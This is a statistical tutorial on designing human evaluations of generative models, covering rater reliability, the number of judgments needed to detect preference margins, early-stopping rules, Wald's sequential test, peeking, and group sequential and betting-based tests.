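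To decide how many raters to use in *ImagenHub*, Ku, Li and colleagues (2023) had ten people rate 15 images from the image generator Midjourney. The average score stayed near 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of raters, while alpha fell from about 0.70 with three raters to 0.64 with ten. The researchers concluded that extra raters made the score slightly less reliable, and chose three to save effort.

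But alpha measures agreement between individual raters, so a fall in alpha doesn't mean their average has become less reliable. With an alpha of 0.64, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.84 for the average of three raters and 0.95 for the average of ten. The test was also too small to show how well raters agree in general. In the full evaluation, which used 197 prompts, alpha was 0.51 for Midjourney and 0.34 for DALL·E 3. At 0.34, the average of three raters has a reliability of only about 0.61.

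Each rater in *ImagenHub* graded a whole set of images, so differences in strictness could affect the models' average scores. For image quality, DALL·E 3 scored 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and Midjourney scored 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.06. These deviations appear to measure the spread among the three raters' averages. If different people rated the two models, the gap of 0.13 has a typical error of about 0.09, and differences in strictness could explain much of the gap.

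Zhang, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Eval-100K*, needed scores for 60,000 images and 40,000 videos, partly to train an automatic grader. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, recommends 15 raters per item. Zhang and colleagues considered this impractical and collected at least three ratings per item for training and at least 12 for testing, on both visual quality and match to the prompt. The dataset cost about $150,000, including its 960,000 ratings. At the same cost per rating, 15 ratings per item on both measures would have cost about $470,000.

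Using more raters for the test items was sensible, because errors in those scores would make the automatic grader look worse than it was. For most items, the variance between ratings was below 0.3 on a scale of 1 to 5. At 0.3, the average of three raters has a typical error of 0.32 points, compared with 0.16 for twelve and 0.14 for fifteen. So falling short of the recommendation made the test scores only slightly less accurate. *Through the LENS* (2026) also compared human and automatic scores item by item, and collected ten ratings for each of its 80 outputs.

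A better grading task can sometimes replace extra raters. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people marked the flawed parts of an image instead of giving it an overall score, and alpha reached 0.82 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.89). An evaluator would need to average the scores of four or five raters, each with a reliability of 0.5, to match that.

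An evaluator can also add raters only when the first ones disagree. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) started with three ratings per image and collected three more when the scores differed by at least 2 points. For yes/no grades, two raters can grade each image, and a third can grade it only if they disagree. This gives the same verdict as a majority of three, because two matching grades already decide the vote. If the first two raters disagree on 10% of the images, the evaluator pays for an average of 2.1 ratings per image instead of three.

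## How many judgments it takes to tell two models apart

In a paired comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt, one from each model, and picks the better one. The preference margin, δ, is how far a model's win rate is from 50%. A model that wins 56% of the time has a margin of 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

### From a margin to a number of judgments

Suppose the evaluator collects n independent judgments without ties. If raters have no overall preference, the observed win rate has a typical error of 0.5/√n. A test at the 5% significance level reports a difference only if the observed rate is at least 1.96 typical errors from 50%. To have 90% power, the true margin must be 1.28 typical errors larger still, because bad luck pulls the observed rate down by more than that only 10% of the time. The margin therefore has to equal 3.24 × 0.5/√n, which gives

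n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ².

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) recommends this formula for planning. For a win rate of 56%, it gives 2.63 / 0.06², or about 731 judgments.

| True win rate | Judgments for 90% power | Power with 100 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 6,600 | 7% |
| 55% | about 1,050 | 17% |
| 56% | 731 | 22% |
| 60% | 263 | 52% |
| 70% | 66 | 99% |

The last column matters because small tests have been common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median human evaluation of generated text covered 100 items. With 100 judgments, an observed win rate has to reach about 60% to be significant. If the true rate is 56%, the result usually won't be significant, and when it is, the observed margin will be larger than the true one.

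*SceneSmith* (2026), which presents a system for generating indoor scenes, reports this limit more openly than most papers. In its evaluation, 205 people compared the system's scenes with those of other systems or of altered versions of itself. They gave 3,051 responses across 14 comparisons. The study had 95% power to detect win rates of 63% or more. It would have needed 6 times as many responses to detect a win rate of 55%, and 18 times as many to detect 53%. Each person received $12.50 for judging 15 pairs, or about 83 cents per pair. At that rate, 731 judgments cost about $610, and the roughly 2,900 needed to detect a win rate of 53% cost about $2,400.

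### Which margin to plan for

The evaluator has to put a margin into the formula before measuring one. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, and takes the 56% in the example from a pilot of 50. But 28 wins in 50 gives a 95% interval of about 41% to 70%. That range includes both a win rate of 50%, which would mean the models don't differ, and one of 70%, for which 66 judgments would be enough.

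If the true win rate is 56%, about one pilot in three will show 60% or more. An evaluator relying on such a pilot would plan for at most 263 judgments, which would detect the real margin no more than about half the time. About one pilot in six will put the wrong model ahead.

Other fields have had the same problem. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calls pilot studies in psychology "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes. According to *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation of medical trials, 60 to 100 people is a reasonable number for estimating how often an event occurs. That is enough for a rough rate, but with 100 judgments the typical error is still 5 points, nearly as large as the margin in the example.

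Sim (2019) argues in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* that researchers should set the target effect by judging the smallest difference that would be important. For example, a company might decide to replace its current model only if users prefer the new one at least 55% of the time. It then needs about 1,050 judgments, whatever a pilot shows. A pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and estimating how often raters call a tie.

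Leaderboard scores can also give a poor estimate of the margin between two related models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter their own prompts and vote between answers from two unnamed models. Its leaderboard gives each model one score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analysed 1.8 million of these votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). In one example, the scores predicted that yi-large-preview would beat yi-large 55% of the time, but it won 65% of the 229 votes between them that weren't ties. Under the formula, a 55% win rate requires about 1,050 judgments, but a 65% win rate requires only 117.

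This example is extreme. Between versions of the same model, a predicted win rate of 55% typically corresponded to an actual rate of about 57%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that raters comparing near-copies focus on the few details that differ. An evaluator who wants to know which of two versions is better should therefore collect direct comparisons. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, win rates estimated from about 260 direct votes had a typical error of 3 points.

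### How small are real margins?

Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive judgments. Six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 judgments to detect, slightly more than a pair on the site typically gets.

Over all 34 pairs, the median margin was 0.321, equivalent to a win rate of 82%, which 26 judgments are enough to detect. But this median is a misleading guide for planning. Lee explains that clear contests tend to attract more votes, so they are more likely to reach 200 judgments and enter the analysis. An evaluator who collected only 26 judgments would detect a 56% win rate about 9% of the time.

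The lower end of the range is more relevant to small improvements, but 34 pairs are too few to estimate it precisely. A tenth of the margins were below about 0.082, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.186 for that cutoff. Detecting a margin of that size could therefore take anywhere from about 76 to 809 judgments.

Lee found small margins for images and code too. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human preferences between generated images, 710 of 5,016 comparisons (14.2%) had observed margins of 0.10 or less. In BigCodeArena, where people can run two models' code before voting, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) did. Running the code can show whether it works, but people may also care how readable it is or how its interface looks.

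These two shares are much weaker evidence than the one for Chatbot Arena, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten judgments. With ten, an observed margin of 0.10 or less means four, five or six wins. A model that truly wins 75% of the time lands in that range in 22% of tests, while two equally preferred models fall outside it in 34%. Chance can therefore create near-ties or hide them. The Pick-a-Pic figure also treats each prompt as a separate comparison, so it doesn't show how often two image models are close overall.

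### Can the evaluator spend judgments more cleverly?

Suppose prompts fall into types, such as coding, translation and poetry, and the margin can differ between them. When margins are small, the information in a judgment is roughly proportional to the square of the margin for that type. If the margin is the same size for every type, every judgment is equally informative, so moving judgments between types gains nothing.

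Lee proves more generally that, for any division of the budget, the worst case is that the whole difference lies in the type that received the fewest judgments relative to its share of prompts. The safest plan is therefore to give each type judgments in proportion to its share. No other plan can do much better in the worst case, even if it adapts to the results.

A screening round can help when the difference is concentrated in a few types. Suppose there are ten equally common types, and one model wins 70% of the time on one of them and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 52%, which takes about 6,600 judgments to detect. An evaluator could instead collect 50 judgments per type, keep the three types with the largest observed margins, and test only those. The type where the models differ will almost always be among the three. The model's average win rate on those three is about 56.7%,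 which takes about 590 new judgments to detect, for a total of about 1,090 including the screening round.

The new test, however, shows only that raters prefer one model on certain types of prompt. Users who send all ten types would still prefer it only 52% of the time. Lee's theory also counts differences that cancel out. If one model wins 60% of the time on half the prompts and 40% on the rest, there are large differences to detect, but raters prefer neither model overall.

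Lee tested screening by repeatedly sampling existing judgments. On Chatbot Arena, screening didn't increase power on average and sometimes reduced it. That test was limited because prompts rarely repeated, so Lee had to group them coarsely, for example by language. On MT-Bench's 80 questions, screening raised average power over 15 pairs of models from 6.7% to 8.1%. Most pairs gained nothing, and the largest gain was 17.5 percentage points.

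### Curated prompts

Lee argues that evaluators can widen the margins between models by replacing users' prompts with a curated set such as MT-Bench. For the same pairs of models, the median variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee concludes that curated prompts remove noise and make each judgment more informative.

The variances don't establish this. Almost every Arena prompt had only one judgment for a given pair of models, so random variation between raters and samples counts as variation between prompts. In addition, the total variance of a win-or-lose judgment is 1/4 − δ², where δ is the margin, so a smaller total variance is the same thing as a larger margin and can't explain it.

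Lee's other results are mixed. With equal numbers of judgments, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena, but the Arena figures covered many more pairs of models. Among the well-sampled pairs, the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321), and three of 15 pairs were near-ties.

Carefully chosen prompts can widen the margin between two models. If one of two image models confuses colours, prompts about stacked, coloured objects would probably separate them faster than ordinary requests would. But a designer who mostly needs landscapes would learn very little from the resulting win rate. Lee acknowledges that curated prompts cover less of what users do, and warns against using margins from them to plan a test on open-ended prompts.

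### Ties and votes that aren't independent

The formula counts only decisive judgments. Lee found a median tie rate of 21% among near-ties on Chatbot Arena. In the larger set of votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, 44% of votes comparing versions of the same model were ties. Collecting 731 decisive judgments takes about 930 ratings at a 21% tie rate and about 1,300 at 44%.

Evaluators can also count a tie as half a win for each model. This takes about the same total number of ratings as dropping the ties, because half-wins shrink the margin but also make the average less variable. Lee calculates that half-wins raise the number of judgments needed, but uses the formula for win-or-lose judgments, which ignores the smaller variance.

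Dropping ties hides how often raters had no preference. If 44% of ratings are ties, a win rate of 56% among the rest means raters preferred one model in 31% of all ratings and the other in 25%.

The formula also assumes independent judgments. Lee checked this by grouping votes by prompt, and the standard errors barely changed. But more than 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, so the check could detect little dependence. Grouping by prompt also can't reveal dependence between votes from the same person. If each rater judges 15 pairs and any two votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the evaluator needs 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7 times as many judgments, or about 1,240 instead of 731.

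Bakshi and colleagues found that votes in their main dataset varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes should, and votes in a newer dataset varied 1.13 times as much. Dependence between votes could explain the excess variation, but so could errors in the statistical model that predicted the win rates.

### Inconclusive or equal?

Suppose one model wins 208 of 400 decisive judgments, or 52%. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 57%, so the difference isn't statistically significant. The evaluator can't conclude that the models are equally good, because the data are also compatible with a win rate of 56%.

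To show that two models are practically equal, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The evaluator first decides which differences are too small to matter, for instance those that give a win rate between 45% and 55%. The evaluator then tests whether the data rule out a true rate of 55% or more, and whether they rule out a rate of 45% or less. If the data rule out both, each at the 5% level, the evaluator can claim equivalence. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between 45% and 55%.

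| Observed result | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 52% of 400 | 47.9% to 56.1% | inconclusive |
| 51% of 2,000 | 49.2% to 52.8% | practically equal |
| 52% of 10,000 | 51.2% to 52.8% | a real difference, but too small to matter |
| 60% of 400 | 56.0% to 64.0% | a difference that matters |

Showing that the win rate lies within 5 points of 50% takes about 1,080 judgments for 90% power if the models are exactly equal, close to the number needed to detect a 5-point margin. It takes about 2,400 if the true win rate is 52%, and about 21,000 if it is 54%. The number grows without limit as the true difference approaches the bound, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out.

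The evaluator has to choose the bounds before seeing the results, because any two models will count as equivalent if the range is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates bounds from its own data, but only to report which effects it can rule out, and it doesn't claim equivalence. Fixed bounds can also reduce the number of judgments needed in tests that allow early stopping, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses bounds of 2 points for this.

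*TextSeal* (2026) used an equivalence test to check whether a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in a language model's text, made answers noticeably worse. Three people compared the watermarked and ordinary answers to each of 6,000 questions in five languages. The study took the majority choice for each question and counted a three-way split as a tie. It defined equivalence as a difference of less than 5 percentage points between the share of all questions on which raters preferred the watermarked answer and the share on which they preferred the ordinary one.

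Overall, raters preferred the watermarked answer on 643 questions and the ordinary one on 620. The difference was 0.4 points, with a 90% interval of −0.6 to 1.4, so the two versions were equivalent by this standard. In Arabic, the counts were 201 and 181 out of 1,000 questions. That difference wasn't significant, but its interval reached 5.2 points, so the result showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

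The many ties made equivalence easier to show. Only 270 of the 2,000 English questions produced a clear preference. One version could have won about 68% of those 270 and still led by less than 5 percentage points over all the questions. Measuring the lead over all the questions is sensible for judging how many users would notice the watermark, but not for judging which version people choose when they do notice a difference.

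A tie is not always evidence that two outputs are equally good. *TextSeal* counted 706 questions on which the three raters all gave different judgments, and 1,157 on which most raters considered both answers bad. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that rating systems for models predicted votes slightly better when they ignored ties, and suggests that ties may depend on the prompt as well as the models. If both models answer a prompt perfectly because it is easy, or both fail because it is hard, the tie reveals little about how they compare on other prompts.

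## Stopping at the first success or after a run of failures

The calculations so far mostly assume that the evaluator decides beforehand how many samples to grade. In practice, people often stop at the first success or give up after repeated failures. These habits are stopping rules too, even if unwritten. They can save a lot of grading, but they change what the results mean.

### Grading until something works

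Suppose an evaluator grades images of the cubes one at a time and stops at the first success, or after k failures. The evaluator always grades the first image, grades the second only if the first failed, and grades the third only if the first two failed. The expected number of images graded is therefore

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(k−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p.

If each image succeeds with probability p = 0.2 and the limit is k = 10 images, an evaluator who stops at the first success grades about 4.5 images on average instead of ten. The verdict under the rule "at least one of ten succeeds" is the same as if the evaluator had graded all ten, because a later image can't undo an earlier success.

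| Success probability p | Images graded on average, at most ten |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 20% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

Three ratings of an image cost 15 cents in Otani and colleagues' test. At that price, the rule would save about $83 on 100 prompts if p were 20% on each. It saves much less on a difficult benchmark, because the evaluator still has to grade ten images for every prompt on which the model never succeeds.

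Grading one image at a time is slow if raters have to wait for each other. The evaluator can work in rounds, sending out the first image for every prompt, then the second image for every prompt without a success, and so on. If a second rater checks each pass, a prompt's series should end only when that rater agrees, because one wrong pass could otherwise end it before a real success.

With this rule, the evaluator also knows the verdict for any smaller number of samples, because they know which image succeeded first. But they can't tell whether the model would have succeeded on most or all of the ten.

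### What happens to the success rate

An evaluator who stops at the first success may be tempted to estimate p by dividing one success by the number of images graded. This estimate is too high on average. If p = 0.2, the first image succeeds 20% of the time and gives an estimate of 100%. The first success comes on the second image 16% of the time and gives an estimate of 50%. Without a limit on the number of images, the average estimate is

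p × log(1/p) / (1 − p),

which is 0.40 when p is 0.20. Stopping after ten failures and recording 0% hardly helps, since the average is still 0.39.

Stopping at the first success also biases the formula for estimating pass@k from groups of samples. The proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) that the formula is unbiased relies on every order of the grades being equally likely, but under this stopping rule the success always comes last. For the series fail, fail, pass, the formula gives a 67% chance of at least one success in two samples, even though the rule only allows a third sample if the first two failed.

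With many prompts, the evaluator could instead divide the total successes by the total images graded. This works well if p is the same for every prompt, but otherwise hard prompts count too much because they use more images. Suppose p is 90% on half the prompts and 10% on the rest, so the true average is 50%. With at most ten images per prompt, dividing the totals gives about 22%, while calculating a rate for each prompt and averaging the rates gives about 59%.

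### Waiting for more than one success

An evaluator can get an unbiased estimate by continuing until r successes, where r is at least 2. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, credits the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with the first discussion of the method in 1945, and with the estimate

(r − 1) / (n − 1),

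where n is the number of samples drawn. The last sample is a success because the rule required one, so the estimate leaves it out and uses the rate among the others.

In the series of ten images, the second success came on the seventh image. Stopping there gives an estimate of 1/6, or 17%, while dividing two by seven would give 29%. Any single estimate can still be far off, but the errors average out over many repetitions.

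The formula doesn't work for r = 1, because it gives 0 when the first success comes after the first image and 0/0 when it comes on the first. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) quotes a result by the statistician Morris DeGroot that shows which unbiased estimates exist. For r = 1, his formula allows only one, which is 100% if the first image succeeds and 0% otherwise. So an evaluator who stops at the first success can still get an unbiased average over many prompts by counting only the first image for each. In the example with easy and hard prompts, this gives the correct average, 50%.

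Waiting for a set number of successes is most useful when p is small and the evaluator does not know how small. Mendo reports that for r of at least 3, the mean squared error of Haldane's estimate, divided by p², is always below 1/(r − 2). With 27 successes, the typical error is therefore less than 20% of p, whether p is 20% or 1%. Reaching 27 successes takes 135 images on average when p is 20% and 2,700 when p is 1%. If the evaluator instead drew a fixed 135 images, the typical error would be 17% of p when p is 20%, but 86% of p when p is 1%. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, describes confidence intervals for this kind of sampling whose width is also proportional to p.

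But if the model can't do the task at all, the evaluator will never stop sampling, so the rule needs a limit on the number of samples. The estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator uses Haldane's formula when the r successes arrive within the limit, and the ordinary success rate when they don't.

It is often simpler to report the stopping rule and every grade in order. Readers can then choose a suitable estimate and see how uncertain it is when the series is short. For instance, if the first success comes on the third image, a 95% interval for the success rate p runs from about 1% to 84%. An evaluator who needs a more precise estimate can draw a new batch of a fixed size.

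Stopping early doesn't always distort an estimate this much. Pilditch stopped tests once the estimate was precise enough, and the choice of items used before the stop changed yes/no scores by at most 0.012.

### Giving up after a run of failures

Some evaluators keep sampling until the model fails several times in a row, which any model with a success rate p below 100% will eventually do. If a model succeeds half the time, there is about a 51% chance that ten images will include three failures in a row, and an evaluator who waits for such a run will need 14 images on average.

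The bounds in the section on failed samples don't apply to a run of failures picked out of a longer series. A run of 29 failures is normally enough to rule out p = 10%. But if the evaluator keeps drawing images until 29 failures in a row appear, a model with p = 10% will produce such a run after about 200 images on average, usually after many successes.

A run of failures may also reflect a temporary problem, such as a change made during the test by the company that hosts the model. Chang simulated a probability that fell from about 12% to 1.5% and then recovered. A rule to stop whenever the probability was 2% or lower stopped in 99.9% of the simulations. Adding requirements for stability and low uncertainty reduced this to 10.7%. But the stability check compared each value with the next five, and the simulation used probabilities instead of successes and failures. An evaluator would have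 to draw more samples to make a similar check, and would have only a rough estimate of p at each point.

### Wald's test

An evaluator who wants to stop early with a known risk of error can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a plan in which the investigator sets the acceptable risk of each wrong choice, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose.

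The evaluator first picks two values of p that would lead to different decisions. For a designer who looks through ten images, p = 0.30 gives a 97% chance of finding a usable one, and p = 0.05 gives a 40% chance. The evaluator wants to decide which value fits the model better, with at most about a 5% risk of error either way.

Each image adds to a running total, which measures how strongly the grades favour the low value over the high one. A failure is more likely if p is low, so it adds

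log(0.95 / 0.70) = 0.305.

A success is six times as likely if p is high, so it adds

log(0.05 / 0.30) = −1.792.

The evaluator stops and accepts the low value when the total reaches log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944, or stops and accepts the high value when it reaches −2.944. At either limit, the grades so far are 19 times as likely under the accepted value as under the other.

The table shows the running total if every image fails, and for the ten grades from the first section.

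| Image | Total if every image fails | Grade in the example | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | fail | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.61 | fail | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.92 | pass | −1.18 |
| 4 | 1.22 | fail | −0.88 |
| 5 | 1.53 | fail | −0.57 |
| 6 | 1.83 | fail | −0.26 |
| 7 | 2.14 | pass | −2.06 |
| 8 | 2.44 | fail | −1.75 |
| 9 | 2.75 | pass | −3.54, stop: high |
| 10 | 3.05, stop: low | not graded | |

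The evaluator stops and chooses p = 0.05 after ten straight failures, or p = 0.30 after two straight successes. One success cancels nearly six failures, so if the first image succeeds, the evaluator needs 16 failures in a row after it to choose p = 0.05.

#### How many images it saves

With these two values, the test needs about 14 images on average if p is 5% and about 10 if p is 30%. A test with a fixed number of images would need 24 to keep both risks below 5%. The sequential test's actual risks are about 3% when p is 5% and 4.5% when p is 30%. They are below 5% because the total usually passes a limit instead of landing exactly on it.

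*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the sequential test to AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The test checks whether a system still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109. For the sequential test, *AgentAssay* gives averages of about 52 trials if the success rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The figure of 34 looks too low, because Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 in both cases. Even at 54, the sequential test would halve the number of trials.

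*AgentAssay* also cites a theorem by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer samples on average at either of the two chosen values. The theorem doesn't cover values in between, where the evidence is mixed. In the example with the cubes, a model with p = 15% takes about 20 images on average, and the test is about equally likely to accept either value. Some series last much longer, so the evaluator should set a limit and report any series that reaches it as undecided.

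#### What the verdict means

Accepting the low value in Wald's test doesn't show that p is 5% or less, because the test will also accept it about a quarter of the time when p is 20%. Chang recommends the test only for choosing between two values fixed beforehand. To claim that p is below some limit, the evaluator needs a bound like those for runs of failures.

The low value also has to allow for grading mistakes. If raters wrongly pass 5% of bad images, a model that can never draw the cubes will pass as often as one with p = 5%. The test above can handle this. But if the evaluator had set the low value at 0.1%, a single wrong pass would have ended the test in favor of the high value, because a pass is 300 times as likely at p = 30% as at p = 0.1%.

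### When nobody declares the rule

Suppose a critic and an enthusiast test the same model on the same prompt. The critic stops at the first failure and the enthusiast stops at the first success. Both report their images and grades accurately and calculate a success rate from the images they graded. The table shows the average rate each would report over many such tests.

| True success probability | Enthusiast's average | Critic's average |
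|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 11% |
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 80% | 89% | 60% |

The difference is even greater if they publish only the last image. The enthusiast then always shows a success and the critic always shows a failure. If p is between 26% and 74%, each has at least a 95% chance of getting the image they want within ten attempts.

A reader who sees only the enthusiast's successful image can't tell how strong the evidence is without knowing how many images the enthusiast was prepared to draw. If it was the only one drawn, a success is six times as likely from a model with p = 30% as from one with p = 5%. If the enthusiast was prepared to draw up to ten, the better model had a 97% chance of producing a success and the worse one had a 40% chance, so the image is only 2.4 times as likely to come from the better model. If the enthusiast would have kept drawing until one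 succeeded, either model would eventually have produced a success, and the image shows only that p isn't zero.

The full list of grades largely solves this problem. If a reader sees two failures followed by a success, the running total is −1.18 whatever made the person stop there, because the chance of getting those three grades in that order is (1 − p)² × p under either rule. However, the list has to include every attempt. If an enthusiast finds nothing in ten images and publishes nothing, readers see only the successful series.

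An evaluator who hasn't declared a limit can also raise it. If none of the first ten images succeeds, the evaluator may draw another ten, and then ten more. With p = 5%, this raises the chance of at least one success from 40% to 64% and then to 79%. A report that mentions only the last batch of ten would make the model look much better than it is.

Looking at an image counts as grading it, even if nobody writes the grade down. If an evaluator generates ten images, notices that the sixth looks right, and sends that one to the raters first, the records will show a success on the first attempt. The evaluator can prevent this by sending images to raters in the order the model produced them.

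### What to fix and publish

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on making tests of language models more efficient. Ling, Lin and colleagues conclude that reliable early stopping needs a statistically valid rule, and that reproducing a test carried out in stages requires complete logs. They also warn that the savings depend on the models, because telling apart two that perform similarly may require almost the whole benchmark.

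For the cubes, the evaluator could write this plan before generating any images: "We will grade images in the order generated. We will stop when two raters pass the same image, or when ten images have failed. We will report whether any image passed, and will not estimate a success rate." The plan should also include the prompt, the settings, the rubric, and rules for handling refusals and images that fail to load.

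An evaluator using Wald's test must also fix the two values of p, the two error risks and the maximum number of images. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every image is a different procedure and needs its own correction, which the next section explains.

Afterwards, the evaluator should publish every grade in order, the reason each series ended, and any series they abandoned. If they departed from the plan, they should say at which image and what they had seen by then. Someone who draws five extra images after ten failures may have a good reason, but readers need to know that the first ten failed.

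## Checking results as they come in

An evaluator who has ordered several hundred human judgments will want to look at the first ones before the rest arrive. Looking does no harm in itself, but stopping because the early results seem decisive does. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* calls this peeking and explains that it invalidates ordinary confidence intervals and p-values. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the models don't differ.)

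Suppose raters compare images from two equally good models, so each judgment is equally likely to favor either one. The evaluator checks after 6, 9 and 12 judgments and stops as soon as an ordinary test is significant at the 5% level. That requires a score of 6–0 at the first check, at least 8–1 at the second, or at least 10–2 at the third. Each check alone has less than a 4% chance of producing a false winner. But of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 judgments, 128 produce a winner at the first check, another 96 at the second and 66 more at the third. The evaluator therefore declares a false winner in 290 sequences, or 7.1%.

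More checks make the problem worse. The table assumes a large test with equally spaced checks.

| Number of checks | False winners with an ordinary 5% test | p-value needed in Pocock's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

An evaluator who keeps adding grades and rerunning an ordinary significance test will eventually find a significant difference between any two models, even equally good ones. Wald's test allows a check after every grade, but the evaluator has to specify two success rates beforehand.

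### A fixed number of checks

In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock described a test for clinical trials that examines results in batches. It is a group sequential test, and it works like this:

1. The evaluator decides how many checks to make and how many judgments to collect before each.
2. After each batch, the evaluator calculates an ordinary p-value from all the judgments so far.
3. The evaluator compares it with a stricter threshold, the same at every check, which keeps the total risk of a false winner at 5%. The last column of the table gives these thresholds.
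4. If the p-value is below the threshold, the evaluator stops and names a winner. Otherwise the next batch follows, until the planned checks run out.

Detecting a win rate of 56% with 90% power takes 731 judgments if the evaluator checks the results only once. If the evaluator checks five times, after every 177 judgments, the test may need up to 885.

| Judgments so far | Win rate needed to stop |
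|---|---|
| 177 | 59.1% |
| 354 | 56.4% |
| 531 | 55.2% |
| 708 | 54.5% |
| 885 | 54.1% |

If the true win rate is 56%, this test stops after about 500 judgments on average. If the models are equally good, it takes about 860, which is more than the test with a single check needs. The O'Brien–Fleming test (1979) starts with very strict thresholds and relaxes them later, so it stops early less often, but its maximum number of judgments is lower.

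Pocock's threshold limits how often the evaluator names a false winner, but it doesn't correct the estimated margin. An evaluator who stops at the first check has seen a win rate of at least 59.1%, even if the true rate is 56%. The test also requires independent judgments and a number of checks fixed in advance. Adding a sixth check after five disappointing ones raises the chance of naming a false winner above the intended limit.

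### What early stopping saved at IBM

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, a study from IBM Research, applied Pocock's method to 206 vision-language models. It describes six reasons to stop:

- Efficacy: the difference between two models is statistically significant.
- Equivalence: any difference between the models is too small to matter.
- Precision: the interval for a model's score is narrow enough.
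- Threshold: the score is clearly above or below a required level.
- Futility: more data are unlikely to reveal a difference that matters.
- Diminishing returns: more data would barely narrow the interval.

Evaluators can combine these rules. In one experiment, the IBM team discarded 86 of the 206 models early because they scored below 60 points, and measured the rest to within 2 points.

The main experiment used existing answers to about 14,400 questions from six datasets. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracted the scores. The team started with 600 questions per model, added 100 at a time, and stopped when the 95% interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points. This cut the cost by 80%. Narrowing the interval to ±1.5 points took about half the questions. Stopping when additional questions brought diminishing returns cut the cost by 44% and lost only 0.13 points of precision.

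Much of the 80% saving came from accepting a less precise score than the full benchmark's, which had an interval of about ±1.35 points. An evaluator who already knew how much the scores varied could have planned a small fixed sample instead. The sequential method helps because evaluators usually don't know the variation in advance.

The team also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically used the whole benchmark. The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. That comparison favours the sequential test because it could use up to twelve times as many questions. The team did not correct for making many comparisons, so some of the reported winners may be false.

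### Betting against the null hypothesis

An evaluator who doesn't know in advance how many checks there will be can use an anytime-valid test. These tests allow a check after every judgment, with no limit on the number. Many of them treat testing as a series of bets against the null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the new model is no better than the old one.

*PACE* (2026) uses such a test to decide whether an AI agent should adopt a changed version of itself. It runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. The same procedure works for raters' preferences between images:

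1. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before each judgment, the evaluator bets a fraction of the stake, say 12%, that the new model will win.
3. A win multiplies the stake by 1.12, and a loss multiplies it by 0.88.
4. The evaluator stops and declares the new model better if the stake reaches 1/α. For a 5% risk of a false winner, that is 20.

If the models are equally good, each bet is fair, so the average stake stays at 1 however long the evaluator plays. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If it were higher, an evaluator who always stopped at 20 would average more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds for any number of checks.

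With a true win rate of 56%, betting 12% of the stake on each judgment makes it grow fastest. The stake then reaches 20 after about 420 judgments on average, though about one test in ten takes more than 800. Betting twice as much would tend to shrink the stake, because the losses would slightly outweigh the wins. The evaluator can change the fraction as results come in, but must choose it before seeing the next judgment.

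These figures are for a test in one direction. An evaluator who wants to detect a difference in either direction can keep two stakes, one on each model, and stop when either reaches 40. This raises the average number of judgments to about 520.

If the budget runs out before the stake reaches 20, *PACE* keeps the old version. This is a sensible default when a change should be adopted only if there is good evidence that it helps.

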